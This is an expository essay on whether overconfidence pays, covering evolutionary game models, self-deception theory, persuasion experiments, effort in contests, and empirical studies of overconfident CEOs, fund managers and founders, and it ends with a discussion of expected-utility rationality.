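Suppose everyone else judges their own strength accurately, and every estimate of a rival's strength is off by e, too high as often as too low. A slightly overconfident individual then claims the resource where an accurate one would hold back in just two situations, which are equally common. In the first, it is stronger than its rival by a little less than e but overrates the rival by e. It gets the resource, worth r, but half the time the rival has underrated it and it must fight, at a cost of c. Its average gain is r − c/2. In the second, it is weaker by a little more than e but underrates the rival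 by e. The rival always claims, and the overconfident individual loses c. Slight overconfidence is therefore advantageous if r − c/2 is greater than c, which means that the resource must be worth more than one and a half times the cost of a fight.

Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013), in *The evolution of error*, report the same condition, along with a lower threshold of 0.7 for errors that vary continuously. For normally distributed errors, the threshold is between 0.67 and 0.8, depending on their size. Overconfidence can thus be advantageous even if the harm from a fight exceeds the value of the resource, because the rival often makes no claim.

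With normal errors, slight underconfidence is advantageous when the ratio of benefits to costs is below the threshold. *Overconfidence is universal?*, which compares four populations, points out that the model leads to either bias depending on this ratio. Johnson and Fowler speculated that humans had faced high ratios for most of their history, but the model cannot establish that.

The surviving bias can be very large. Suppose that r is 4 and c is 1, and that both the judgement errors and the differences in strength between random pairs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The evolutionarily stable bias is then about 1.18, enough for an individual of average strength to believe that it is stronger than 95 per cent of the population. Average earnings per encounter are:

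| | Against an accurate rival | Against an overconfident rival |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate individual earns | 1.50 | 1.19 |
| Overconfident individual earns | 1.95 | 1.38 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. The overconfident type earns more than the accurate type against either type of rival, but an overconfident population earns less than an accurate one because its members fight in about 60 per cent of encounters, compared with 17 per cent.

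The overconfident individual gains because the accurate type in this model follows a poor rule. The accurate type claims the resource only if it thinks it is stronger, regardless of r and c, which leaves a valuable resource unclaimed in a sixth of the encounters between accurate individuals. The overconfident individual's gain does not come from commitment, since its rival does not know about the bias.

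### Whether the belief has to be false

Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, objected that such accounts blur the difference between a biased belief and a biased outcome. A biased outcome is bad for an animal by definition, because it departs from the best available choice, but a biased belief may be harmless or even useful, depending on how the animal turns beliefs into actions. Ramírez and Marshall (2015), in *Self-deception can evolve under appropriate costs*, restated two criticisms of Johnson and Fowler's model: resources can go unclaimed because both sides decide at once, and the decision rule is arbitrary because it ignores benefits and costs. Someone who is certain to face a fight should fight if the chance of winning is greater than c/r, the cost of fighting divided by the value of the prize. When the prize is worth four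 times the cost, a 30 per cent chance is enough to justify fighting, even for someone who estimates that chance correctly.

The example above illustrates the objection. An accurate individual who claims unless the rival looks stronger by more than 1.18 makes the same choices as one who overrates itself by 1.18 and claims whenever it feels stronger, so both earn 1.38 in the overconfident population. The accurate one could earn more by allowing for the fact that a rival who looks exceptionally strong is usually somewhat weaker than it looks.

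*The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) describes a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of winning $10,000 and a 99 per cent chance of losing $1. Accepting it is sensible even for someone who knows the odds and expects to lose the dollar. In both the paper's model and its experiment, when one error was more harmful than the other, people made the less harmful one more often. A cue meant to trigger an evolved bias towards seeing intentional agents everywhere had no detectable effect on choices in the experiment.

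In reply to such objections, Johnson and colleagues agree that accurate calculation could produce the same behaviour. They argue that brains are poor at tracking how likely and how harmful every possible error is, and that a bias may use fewer biological resources, work faster, or evolve more easily from existing mental mechanisms. A bias might also persist if every small step towards a better system lowered fitness. In their view, Johnson and Fowler's overconfident individuals choose as well as a fully informed rational actor who adds a suitable risk premium, but need much less information.

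That reasonably explains why a shortcut might evolve, but not why it would be a false belief about oneself when an eagerness to claim would work just as well. An eager animal that judged its own strength accurately could also use that judgment for other decisions, such as how far to travel from shelter. Since eagerness could also lead to frequent claiming, such claiming does not by itself show that the claimants are overconfident.

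Ramírez and Marshall tested whether overconfidence could survive under a better decision rule. In their version, one individual owns the resource and another challenges for it. A challenged owner estimates its chance of winning and defends if the estimate is above c/r. They found that overconfidence still evolves under certain conditions.

A bias can help such an owner if its estimate is faulty. Suppose an owner of average strength in the population described above faces a challenger who looks stronger by 0.8, with r again four times c. If the owner trusts this impression, it puts its chance of winning at 21 per cent and gives up. Its true chance is about 32 per cent, because owners usually overestimate rivals who look that strong. Overrating itself by 0.2 would raise the owner's estimate to 27 per cent, and it would rightly defend. Its overconfidence would partly offset its misjudgement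 of the rival, much as one of the barterer's biases made up for the other in the example at the start.

Repeated contests can restore commitment, because rivals learn from what an individual does. In the model of *Learning, exploitation and bias in games*, members of a group choose between two actions over many rounds, and those who end up with the more selfish action do better. Selection then favours individuals who overvalue that action. For example, if one of two flatmates who both want a clean kitchen persistently underrates the benefit of cleaning, the other may learn that the kitchen stays dirty unless she cleans it herself. She doesn't need to know what he believes, just as the firm that took turns with an optimistic competitor only had to see its output.

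### Believing one's own exaggerations

In the 1970s, the biologist Robert Trivers proposed a more direct use for false beliefs, an idea he later developed with the psychologist William von Hippel. On their account, people deceive themselves because it makes them better at deceiving others. The argument has several steps, and each could fail separately.

One theory of self-deception starts from the premise that people often gain by making others think too well of them. Being fooled harms their audience, so selection also favours the ability to detect lies. A conscious liar may blush, blink or change his tone of voice, and suppressing these signs takes mental effort. Someone who believes the lie shows no such signs and makes no such effort. Self-deception can spread if the advantage of convincing others is greater than the harm from acting on a false belief. Under this theory, people can also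 retain some of the truth unconsciously, which might limit the harm.

Without the premise that knowingly lying takes extra effort, a deliberate liar, like the firm that only pretended to overrate demand, would always do better than a self-deceiver. Ramírez and Marshall built the premise into an extended version of their model. Each individual had one bias in how strong it believed itself to be and another in how strong it appeared to rivals, and deceiving rivals took less effort if the individual also deceived itself. Selection favoured individuals who did both. The model makes the theory precise, but because it assumes the premise, it doesn't test whether lying really takes that much effort.

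Critics often object that a bluffer who scares off nine rivals may be badly hurt by the tenth. Ramírez and Marshall's model includes fights, and it shows that self-deception can survive this danger under suitable costs. Dawson and de Meza, in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, object instead that if self-deception is widespread, a sincere boast is weak evidence of ability, so it is unclear why anyone believes it.

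A simple example suggests how self-deception can persist even when it does not fool listeners on average. Suppose all candidates deserve a rating of 60, but half sincerely believe they deserve 80. An interviewer who knows about the inflation but cannot tell which candidates inflate subtracts 10 from every self-rating, so the inflated candidates are rated 70 and the accurate ones 50. Once everyone inflates, the interviewer subtracts 20 and rates them all correctly. Inflation then no longer gives anyone an advantage, but a single accurate candidate would be rated 40. This explains why self-deception survives better than it explains how it arose.

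Dawson and de Meza also ask why evolution would make people both overconfident and averse to losses, since overconfidence encourages action and loss aversion discourages it. The combination may suit someone who needs to impress others more than he needs to act. His sincere high opinion of himself could win him admiration, while his dislike of losing could keep him out of many fights.

### Experiments on persuasion and status

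Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested the theory most directly in *Deception and self-deception* (2019), which reports two experiments with 688 participants in total. The participants first did a demanding mental task. The experimenters then told half of them that they could earn money by convincing other people, face to face, that they had done well. Before these conversations, all participants privately stated how well they thought they had performed. Those who knew they would be trying to persuade someone were more overconfident than the others.

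Schwardmann and van der Weele also gave participants noisy feedback on their performance, so that luck made some more confident than others with the same ability. The luckier participants were more persuasive, which is good evidence that confidence itself persuades people, rather than some talent that accompanies it. But people have little opportunity to suffer from acting on an inflated belief during a short conversation, so the experiment measures the benefit of self-deception much better than its harm.

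In *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion* (2017), Megan Smith, Trivers and von Hippel studied how people come to believe what they are paid to say. They asked 306 participants to watch videos of a man called Mark and then write an essay about him, with a bonus for being persuasive. Some had to make him seem likeable and others unlikeable. Participants could stop watching at any time, and they tended to stop early if the first videos suited their task. This left them with a one-sided opinion of Mark, which made their essays more convincing.

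Scientific American quotes the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who doubts that "self-deception" is the right name for such biases, since no part of the mind is deliberately fooling another. He also thinks overconfidence may backfire in the long run. That possibility matters more here than the name, since selection depends on what people believe and earn.

*A status-enhancement account of overconfidence* (Anderson, Brion and colleagues, 2012) includes evidence from longer-lasting groups. In one of its six studies, 242 business students marked the items they recognized on a list of historical names, events and literary works. The researchers had invented some of the items, so students who marked many of these were claiming knowledge they could not have. These students had higher status in their work groups at the end of the term. In another study, overconfident people behaved in ways that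 made them look competent to others. Increasing people's desire for status also made them more overconfident.

Here the advantage comes from others misjudging ability, as with the applicant who interviews too well.

People may also become overconfident because they have scared off their competition. *Strategic Competition and Self-Confidence* compares an environment where participants had an incentive to overstate their ability, to deter competitors, with one that removed this incentive. Overconfidence persisted in the first environment and vanished in the second. Participants who won because nobody challenged them raised their opinion of themselves as if they had won a real competition, while those who stayed out did not lower theirs. Exaggerated messages also raised their recipients' confidence.

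A successful bluff removes the evidence that would have corrected the belief behind it, which weakens the common objection that experience should cure overconfidence. Suppose a woman thinks she is equally likely to be good, and win 80 per cent of real contests, or mediocre, and win 40 per cent. One real victory should raise her belief that she is good from 50 to 67 per cent, and a second should raise it to 80. If two opponents instead withdraw because of her boasts, she learns nothing about her skill, but she also reaches 80 per cent if she counts both withdrawals as victories.

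### Advisers who compete by sounding certain

In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (2011), Joseph Radzevick and Don Moore studied how buyers choose between experts. In one experiment, participants earned money by guessing people's weights from photographs, and in each of eight rounds they could buy advice from one of four advisers. Before buying, they could see each adviser's confidence but not the adviser's guess. The more confident advisers sold more advice, and advisers expressed increasing certainty over the rounds. This escalation disappeared when each buyer had only one adviser and decided whether to buy.

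Buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong before, but their preference for confidence was stronger. Competition therefore rewarded overprecision, even though an honest account of how uncertain the guesses were would have served buyers better. The experiment concerns what advisers say, and a calculating adviser could express certainty without feeling it. Such a market selects for sincere overconfidence only if insincere certainty is harder to keep up, which is again Trivers's premise about lying.

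### After the truth comes out

The penalty for exposure depends on what the overconfident person said. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues studied imaginary court witnesses in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007). Participants found confident witnesses more believable at first. When an error came to light, a witness who had been confident about the mistaken detail lost more credibility than one who had been unsure of it, and the less confident witness could then seem more credible. Participants seemed to care whether a witness's confidence matched their accuracy.

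Jessica Kennedy, Cameron Anderson and Don Moore reached a different conclusion in *When overconfidence is revealed to others* (2013). In three studies, group members still thought well of their overconfident colleagues after learning how well those colleagues had really performed.

Later experiments help reconcile these results. In *Is overconfidence a social liability?* (2019), Tenney and colleagues had participants assess potential collaborators and advisers who expressed confidence either in words or through their manner. Both forms of confidence helped until participants saw how the person had performed. People who had made overconfident statements were then rated lower than cautious people, while those who had only looked confident kept their advantage unless their manner was clearly tied to a claim that turned out to be false.

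Selection through reputation should therefore favour a confident manner over confident predictions, at least where others eventually see results. A relaxed manner commits a person to no specific claim, so it is hard to prove wrong. This makes it safer than a prediction, both for people who have deceived themselves and for people who only imitate confidence.

### Effort in tournaments

Overconfidence also affects how hard people try once they enter a contest. Economists often model this with a game that Gordon Tullock introduced, in which each person's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. If two equally able people compete for a prize worth 100, each unit of effort costs 1, and both judge their chances correctly, each puts in 25 and nets 25 on average. In *How confidence heterogeneity shapes effort and performance in tournaments and contests* (2025), Luís Santos-Pinto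 and Petros Sekeris study how differences in confidence change effort and success.

Suppose a contestant believes that each unit of her effort counts double, and her rivals know she believes it. The belief encourages her, because extra effort seems to do more for her chances. It also makes her think she is further ahead, or less far behind, than she is. She relaxes if she believes she is already winning, because the added security outweighs the encouragement, and tries harder if she believes she is behind. In the table, "twice as able" means that each unit of her effort really counts for two of her rival's.

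| Overconfident contestant | Her effort | Each rival's effort | Her chance of winning | She earns | Earnings if accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As able as her one rival | 22.8 | 25.0 | 48% | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Twice as able as her one rival | 18.5 | 23.8 | 61% | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| Half as able as her one rival | 25.0 | 22.8 | 35% | 10.4 | 11.1 |
| One of ten equals | 24.3 | 7.5 | 27% | 2.2 | 1.0 |

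Against an equal rival, she loses only about 0.05. No visible bias could help her there, because a small change in her effort barely changes the rival's best effort. This contest is a rare exception to Heifetz and colleagues' theorem.

When abilities differ, modest underconfidence does better than overconfidence. A stronger contestant who thinks she is only equal to her rival works harder, which discourages the rival, and she earns 45.6 instead of 44.4. A weaker contestant who thinks she is half as good as she really is puts in only about 12 units of effort. Her rival then relaxes, and she earns 12.5 instead of 11.1.

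The weaker contestant who overrates herself wins 35 per cent of the time instead of 33, but she earns less once her effort is deducted. An organisation that promotes winners regardless of how much effort they used would therefore favour overconfidence, while selection by net earnings would remove it.

What she is overconfident about also matters. Someone who underrates how tiring the effort will be has a reason to try harder whether she is ahead or behind. If the stronger contestant underrates the cost of effort by a third, she puts in 28.1, her rival drops to 18.75, and she earns 46.9. Employers may also benefit from such errors. *Positive Self-Image in Tournaments* (Santos-Pinto, 2010) finds that, under various conditions, firms that set prizes for workers who overrate their own productivity, and who know their opponents do the same, make higher profits than they would if the workers judged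 themselves accurately.

Overconfidence about ability becomes profitable in the contest among ten equals. The overconfident contestant still thinks she has less than an even chance, so she tries much harder, and her nine rivals each cut back from 9 to 7.5 because they know she will. Here she gains because her bias commits her to trying harder and her rivals know it. If they did not know and still put in 9 each, she would lose 0.9 on average instead of earning 2.2.

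When everyone shares the bias, the result again depends on the number of contestants. If the prize is worth 100, two people who both count their own effort double put in 22.2 each and earn 27.8 each. That is more than two accurate people would earn, because each biased contestant thinks she is ahead and puts in less effort. Ten such people put in 14.9 each, for a total of 149, which is more than the prize is worth, and each loses 4.9 on average.

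## Whether overconfident executives, fund managers and founders prosper

In the models, an optimistic manager can raise his firm's profit because rivals know about his optimism and adjust to it. To find this effect in real companies, researchers would have to show that firms earn more with overconfident managers than with accurate ones, and that rivals or business partners know about the bias and act differently because of it. Higher profit alone is not enough evidence, because the bias can also raise profit by offsetting a manager's caution. Researchers could also check whether the gain varies with market structure, since *CEO confidence bias and strategic choice* shows that it disappears under monopoly, where there are no rivals to respond, and under perfect competition.

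The answer also depends on whose success we measure. Boards choose executives, while competition for customers and capital determines which firms grow, so an overconfident executive could have a successful career while serving his shareholders badly, or the reverse.

### Measuring overconfidence from outside

Most studies of chief executives (CEOs) infer overconfidence from how long they hold stock options, which are rights to buy the company's shares at a fixed price. Galasso and Simcoe (2010), in *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation*, explain that these options typically last ten years and that a CEO can use them after four. If the fixed price is $30 and the shares rise to $50, he can make $20 a share by buying and selling immediately. He cannot sell the option itself or legally insure it by betting against his own company, and his job and much of his wealth already depend on the firm. A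 cautious CEO should therefore take a large gain and invest it elsewhere. One who keeps waiting seems to expect the shares to keep rising.

Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate turned this idea into two widely used measures. A *Longholder* is a CEO who keeps an option into its final year even though the shares began that year at least 40 per cent above the fixed price. A *Holder67* keeps an option when the shares are at least 67 per cent above the fixed price, usually with five years left before it expires. The 67 per cent threshold comes from a model of a moderately cautious CEO with two thirds of his wealth in company stock. Other researchers use share purchases, press reports, forecasts and surveys. Each of these signs can have an explanation other than overconfidence.

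| Sign of overconfidence | What else could explain it |
|---|---|
| Keeping options that a cautious person would use | Inside knowledge, tolerance for risk, tax advantages, inertia, or a board that forbids selling |
| Buying the company's shares before they do badly | Bad luck |
| Press articles that call the CEO confident or optimistic | Good results or good publicity |
| Forecasting higher earnings than the company achieves | Bad luck, or a wish to impress investors |
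| Forecasting a single earnings figure instead of a range | A business whose earnings are easy to predict |
| Giving too narrow a range for the stock market in a survey | Not taking the survey seriously |

Inside knowledge is the most serious rival explanation for the option measures, since a CEO may wait to exercise his options because he knows good news is coming. In *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, Malmendier and Tate (2007) found that the CEOs who waited typically did worse than if they had sold and diversified, which is not what well-informed investors would do. They also found that the press more often called these CEOs confident or optimistic, but this evidence is thin because the average CEO appeared in about nine articles a year, of which fewer than 0.1 on average used such words about him.

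The option measures have another flaw that makes overconfidence look more profitable than it is. Kaplan, Sørensen and Zakolyukina (2021), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, point out that a CEO can hold valuable options only if the share price has gone up. Suppose a hundred overconfident CEOs take large risks, and the share price doubles at fifty of their companies and halves at the rest. Only the first fifty have options worth keeping, so only they count as overconfident, and the other fifty end up in the comparison group.

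The two measures also pick out different numbers of CEOs. Of the 67 whom Kaplan and colleagues studied, 13 per cent were Longholders and 37 per cent met a version of the Holder67 test. In a larger sample discussed below, 53 per cent met the Holder67 test, so it can hardly identify only people with an unusual bias.

Kaplan and colleagues studied what these people are like using assessments by ghSMART, a consulting firm that interviews candidates for senior jobs for about four hours each. Of more than 2,600 candidates, 67 later ran public companies, and nine of those were Longholders. The nine were rated significantly lower on ten of 28 characteristics, including analytical skill, creativity, listening and keeping commitments, and scored lower on a summary measure of general ability. CEOs who forecast higher earnings than their companies achieved showed a similar pattern. CEOs who gave a single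 figure instead of a range did not, so the measures do not all capture the same trait.

Ten of the 28 ratings differ at the 10 per cent level, whereas luck alone would produce about three such differences if the ratings were unrelated. But the ratings overlap heavily, and all ten differences depend on the same nine people. The interviewers also did not rate overconfidence itself. The result still raises the possibility that a company does badly under a Longholder because he is less able, regardless of whether he is overconfident.

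High self-regard may also be justified. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why CEOs are not all cocky and overconfident* describes a six-year study of 106 CEOs of American public companies that separates well-founded self-regard from inflated self-regard. CEOs with well-founded self-regard pay attention to their competitors and calculate their risks, while those with inflated self-regard pursue grandiose strategies that may not suit the market. A measure that mixes the two groups will tend to make overconfidence look more beneficial than it is.

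### Investment and acquisitions

In a 2005 study, where they first used their measures, Malmendier and Tate found that investment depends more on cash flow at companies with overconfident CEOs than at other companies. Such a CEO thinks the stock market undervalues his firm, so he is unwilling to fund projects by selling new shares. He therefore overspends when the firm has cash and may pass up good projects when it does not. Kaplan and colleagues found the same pattern among their 67 CEOs, though only at the 10 per cent level of significance. Less able CEOs showed it too, but being a Longholder still made a difference after the researchers controlled for ability.

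Malmendier and Tate studied acquisitions by 394 large American companies from 1980 to 1994. The odds of an acquisition were 65 per cent higher under an overconfident CEO. If an ordinary CEO had a 10 per cent chance of buying another company in a given year, an overconfident one would have a chance of about 15.5 per cent. The difference was greatest for companies that could pay without outside finance and for purchases in unrelated industries. The result about finance fits the explanation for the investment results, because a CEO who thinks his company's shares are undervalued does not want to pay with them.

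Over the three days around the announcement of an acquisition, the buyer's shares lost 0.90 per cent on average if its CEO was overconfident and 0.12 per cent if he was not. For a company worth $10 billion, this is a loss of $90 million instead of $12 million. A bidder known for overpaying might scare off other bidders and get a lower price, but if this happens, investors do not think it makes up for the overpayment. Malmendier and Tate accept that overconfidence may help firms in other ways, such as through Schelling's credible threats, but they conclude that it does not help in acquisitions.

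*When Overconfident CEOs Deliver Higher Returns* (2026) disputes part of this, arguing that overconfident CEOs can deliver higher returns in acquisition waves, when many companies are buying others. The value of the bias would then depend on timing, and buying early in a wave could help in the same way as entering a market first. But early buyers may also do well because the best targets are still for sale, rather than because they deter rivals.

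The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 American law that increased oversight of public companies, provides stronger evidence about cause and effect. According to *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence*, overconfident CEOs invested less, took fewer risks and paid larger dividends after the act. Their later acquisitions did better, and their companies' operating performance and market value improved. None of this happened at companies with overconfident CEOs that had already met the new requirements, so a change in the economy is unlikely to explain the improvement.

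If a company becomes more valuable when its board restrains an overconfident CEO, he must have been acting on his overconfidence more than was good for shareholders. This is compatible with the theory of commitment, in which too large a bias is harmful, but it suggests that many companies had CEOs who were too overconfident.

### Innovation

Overconfident CEOs do better at innovation. Galasso and Simcoe studied 290 large companies and their 627 CEOs between 1980 and 1994. They counted each company's patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. Companies with overconfident CEOs had about twice as many weighted patents as others in the same industry. Much of this difference was due to the companies rather than the CEOs, and it fell to about 28 per cent once the researchers allowed for each company's earlier record, size and past research spending.

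They also looked at companies that replaced an accurate CEO with an overconfident one, and found no unusual trend in innovation before the change. This makes it less likely that overconfident CEOs just join companies already becoming more inventive. Boards may still hire them as part of a plan to innovate, and that plan could explain some of the result.

Galasso and Simcoe explain their finding with a model of careers. Suppose a CEO is equally likely to be talented or untalented, and nobody, including him, knows which. A bold project succeeds half the time if he is talented and always fails if he isn't. A success would prove his talent and raise his pay to $10 million. After a failure, he would leave for a job that pays $4 million. If he avoids the project, he earns $5 million.

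A CEO who judges his talent accurately expects $5.5 million from trying to innovate, $0.5 million more than from not trying, so he will try only if he values avoiding the effort and worry at less than that. An overconfident CEO who puts his chance of being talented at 70 per cent expects $6.1 million, so he will try if he values avoiding them at less than $1.1 million. If both value it at $0.8 million, only the overconfident CEO tries. He is $0.3 million worse off on average, but the shareholders get an innovation they would not otherwise have had.

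Nobody in this model reacts to the CEO's bias. The bias offsets a conflict between his interests and the shareholders', since he has his career at stake in one project while they can spread their money over many companies. Kaplan and colleagues list several models with a similar idea, including a 2011 model by Campbell and colleagues in which overconfidence leads a cautious CEO to take risks that are good for the firm. An owner could get the same benefit from a CEO who judged the odds accurately but minded risk less.

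The link between overconfidence and patents was stronger in industries with low profit margins, which Galasso and Simcoe take as a sign of strong competition. Their model predicts this, because success against strong competitors is better evidence of talent. The finding doesn't necessarily contradict the theory of commitment, in which the benefit of overconfidence fades as competition becomes perfect, because margins can also be low where a few large firms compete hard, and a firm can patent more without earning more profit.

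David Hirshleifer, Angie Low and Siew Hong Teoh also studied overconfident CEOs in 2012, using press reports as well as stock options to measure overconfidence. Galasso and Simcoe report that an early version of the study linked overconfidence to patenting and to larger swings in share prices. According to Kaplan and colleagues, the published study found that overconfident CEOs ran companies with higher returns on assets and higher stock returns. The option measure selects CEOs whose companies' share prices have risen, so this comparison cannot show that overconfidence caused the higher returns.

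### Suppliers and employees

*Are overconfident CEOs better leaders?* (Phua, Tham and Wei, 2018) is the closest test of whether others respond to overconfidence. A supplier that makes special parts for one customer takes a risk, because its machines may be worth little if the customer drops the product. The paper tests whether suppliers are more willing to take this risk when the customer has an overconfident CEO. The sample was 1,921 American companies from 1993 to 2011, and a supplier counted as *dependent* if it got at least a tenth of its revenue from one of them.

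In an average year, 7.2 per cent of the companies gained a dependent supplier. An overconfident CEO raised the chance by 1.2 percentage points, or about a sixth. The effect appeared among makers of durable goods such as machinery, who need more custom-made parts, but not among other manufacturers. Suppliers to companies with overconfident CEOs also did more research in proportion to their size, mainly when they were small compared with the customer. About a quarter of relationships with dependent suppliers ended in a given year, but the risk was 11 to 20 per cent lower if the customer had an overconfident CEO.

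A commitment effect could work as follows. Suppose a supplier has to spend $10 million on machines and would get back $3 million for each year that a customer keeps ordering. If the customer's product sells badly, a CEO who judges its prospects accurately will drop it after two years, and the supplier will lose $4 million. A CEO who is sure that success is near will keep ordering for four years, so the supplier will get back $12 million. The supplier only has to know that he will keep ordering, even if it doesn't share his optimism. The customer may keep a weak product going for too long, but it could not have launched the product without the supplier.

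The supplier might instead invest because the CEO has convinced it that the product will sell, in which case it is responding to a false belief rather than a commitment. Phua and colleagues found that suppliers responded significantly to a CEO's option holdings but not to press articles about his confidence, so they do not seem to be relying on talk. But a CEO who keeps his options has made a costly bet on the company, and an accurate CEO could make the same bet to impress suppliers. The finding would then show the effect of the bet, as with Schelling's house buyer, rather than the effect of the CEO's temperament.

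A rising share price could also explain part of the result. Phua and colleagues treated the moment a CEO's options become unusually valuable as a display of confidence, and used it to see when suppliers respond. But options become valuable mainly because the share price has gone up, and a supplier has good reason to join a company that is doing well. Phua and colleagues controlled for stock returns over the previous two years, sales growth and acquisitions, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. They also got a similar result from CEOs who bought shares that later did badly. Suppliers could see those purchases but could not have known at the time which shares would do badly.

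The companies did not seem to overpay for their suppliers' loyalty. Among companies with dependent suppliers, those with overconfident CEOs had input costs about 2.3 per cent below average and markups about 16 per cent above it. Their shares also beat those of similar companies whose CEOs were not overconfident by 0.27 per cent a month, after adjustment for common influences on stock returns. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to about 0.55 per cent a month, so the true difference might be nothing or over 6 per cent a year.

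*Can Being Overconfident Make You a Better Leader?* (2018), by the same researchers, reports that companies with overconfident CEOs lose fewer employees, and that their employees put more of their retirement savings into company stock. Lower turnover may help the company. The larger stock holdings suggest that employees have come to share the CEO's optimism, and they could lose both their jobs and their retirement savings if the company fails.

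### How competitors react

A supplier's help is valuable, but the models of product markets are about rivals. Yilmaz (2009), in *Essays on CEO Overconfidence*, studied large American companies that changed their CEO, and argued that overconfidence can help explain how the share prices of both the company and its closest competitor then move. The competitor's share price is a good way to test the models. In them, a visibly optimistic manager lowers a rival's profit if firms set outputs but raises it if they set prices, so a competitor's shares should fall in the first kind of industry and rise in the second.

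But share prices only show what investors expect. To confirm the theory, researchers would have to compare the competitor's output or prices after the appointment with those after a company appoints an accurate CEO.

*The Effect of CEO Overconfidence on Product Market Performance* reports that companies with more overconfident CEOs have better sales than others in their industry. Higher sales alone are not evidence of a commitment effect, because an optimist sells more whether or not anyone responds. In the Cournot duopoly, even a firm with a hidden bias outsold its rival, although the bias lowered its profit. There is a sign of a commitment effect only if the rival sells less than it otherwise would.

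### Getting the job and doing it well

Boards keep appointing overconfident CEOs, although *Overconfident CEOs in Dire Straits* (Kowalzick, Ahrens and colleagues, 2023) describes the evidence on their companies' performance as inconclusive. The paper proposes that overconfidence can help or hinder a company in trouble, and it distinguishes CEOs who were in charge when the trouble began from their successors. A new CEO did not choose the failing strategy, so he may be confident in himself without being confident in that strategy.

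Overconfident people can win promotion without being good at the job. Suppose ten managers of equal ability compete for promotion. Five judge their chances accurately, and their divisions grow by a steady 10 per cent. The other five overrate their chances and take gambles that are equally likely to produce 20 per cent growth or a 5 per cent decline. The gamblers' divisions grow by only 7.5 per cent on average. But if the board promotes the manager with the best record, a gambler will get the job 97 per cent of the time, because at least one of the five is almost certain to be lucky.

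Kaplan and colleagues found no significant difference in later performance between companies with Longholders and the rest, but with just nine Longholders, the study could have detected only a very large difference. They suggest that lower ability and the benefits of boldness may cancel out.

Companies may also gain from an overconfident CEO at his own expense. He overvalues his company's stock options, so he may accept them in place of a larger amount of cash. If he values a package of options at $3 million when an accurate valuation is $2 million, the company can save up to $1 million. The CEO may also lose money by keeping the options for too long. In the sample of Kaplan and colleagues, Longholders entered their options' final year with an average gain of about $2 million that they could have taken immediately.

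### Fund managers

Daniel and Hirshleifer (2016) report in *Overconfident Investors, Predictable Returns, and Excessive Trading* that asset managers as well as private investors trade aggressively even when this brings high risk and low returns after costs. Overconfidence would explain why they continue, though one might expect professionals to lose it quickly because they get results every day. If buying and selling each cost 0.5 per cent, a manager who replaces his whole portfolio once a year has to choose shares that do 1 per cent better than the old ones to break even. A manager who overrates his information will expect to beat this easily.

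In Kyle and Wang's theory, two competing funds may both hire overconfident managers and earn less than two funds with accurate managers would, because either fund would earn even less if it alone switched to an accurate manager. Low returns therefore do not refute the theory. Testing it would require finding out whether managers trade less on a piece of news when they know that an aggressive competitor has it too.

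Trading volume is also a poor measure of a manager's beliefs, because he may have to sell when clients withdraw their money. Comparing the same manager after good and bad years could help, since people tend to credit themselves for their successes. Even then, a fall in returns after a very good year would prove little, because luck rarely lasts. The right comparison is with managers who were equally successful but did not start to trade more.

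### Founders

Founders choose themselves, whereas boards choose CEOs and employers choose fund managers, and optimists are more likely to become founders. Suppose a job pays $50,000 a year, and a business has a 20 per cent chance of paying $200,000 and otherwise pays nothing. The business pays $40,000 on average, so someone who knows the odds and cares only about money will keep the job. Someone who thinks the chance of success is 30 per cent expects $60,000 and starts the business. All the founders in this example are therefore optimists, including the successful ones. A reporter who interviewed only the successful founders might conclude that optimism had made them rich, although it had made founders $10,000 a year poorer on average.

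Optimism may still help people once they have started. Galasso and Simcoe note that earlier research on innovation usually invoked overconfidence to explain why entrepreneurs persist against long odds. Kaplan and colleagues cite an argument that overconfidence gives founders the bravado to keep going, but also evidence that people with high self-esteem often persist when persistence is no longer productive. Persistence helps only if the business is worth saving. It might also attract suppliers, like the one who knew that a CEO would not give up, and early employees, who may accept lower pay from a founder who clearly won't leave for a safe job. But suppliers and employees also need the business to survive, and even a determined founder has to stop when the money runs out.

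To separate these effects, researchers would need to record people's expectations before they start a business and follow all of them, including those who fail. They could then compare optimistic founders with more realistic ones to see whether optimism helps in running a business, and compare founders with similar people who kept their jobs to see whether starting one was a good idea.

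## Whether these results refute expected-utility maximization or relocate it

The founder who left a $50,000 job because she overrated her chances was maximizing expected utility. She multiplied the value of each outcome by the probability she gave it, added up the results and chose the option with the higher total, but her estimate of her chances was too high. Most of the agents in the models resemble her, so the models count against the part of economists' definition of rationality that requires accurate beliefs, but not the part that requires maximizing expected utility given those beliefs.

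### Coherence, accuracy and material payoff

Economists often conflate three claims when they call someone rational. *Coherence* means that a person's preferences and beliefs are consistent enough for her to act as an expected-utility maximizer. *Accuracy* means that her beliefs match the evidence. *Payoff maximization* means that she pursues only material payoff.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s which preferences are coherent in this sense. A person must be able to compare any two options, must not rank options in a circle, and must satisfy a technical condition and an axiom called *independence*. Independence requires that if she prefers one prize to another, she also prefers a given chance of the first prize to the same chance of the second. Many people violate this axiom in an example based on one by the economist Maurice Allais. They prefer a sure $1 million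 to ten chances in eleven of $5 million, but they also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Each option in the second choice is equivalent to an 11 per cent chance of the matching option in the first, so independence requires them to prefer the 11 per cent chance of $1 million.

Few of the agents described so far do anything like this. The spiteful fisher and the vengeful responder have coherent preferences and accurate beliefs, but they want something besides material payoff. The overconfident trader wants only profit and revises his beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, but he overestimates the precision of his signal.

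Friedman's argument requires more than coherent choice, so a visibly optimistic firm that out-earns an accurate one is a counterexample to it, though not to expected utility used only as a standard of coherence. But even an agent programmed to take one action meets that standard, because it behaves as if it ranked that action above all others. A theory that assumed only coherence would therefore predict very little about firms.

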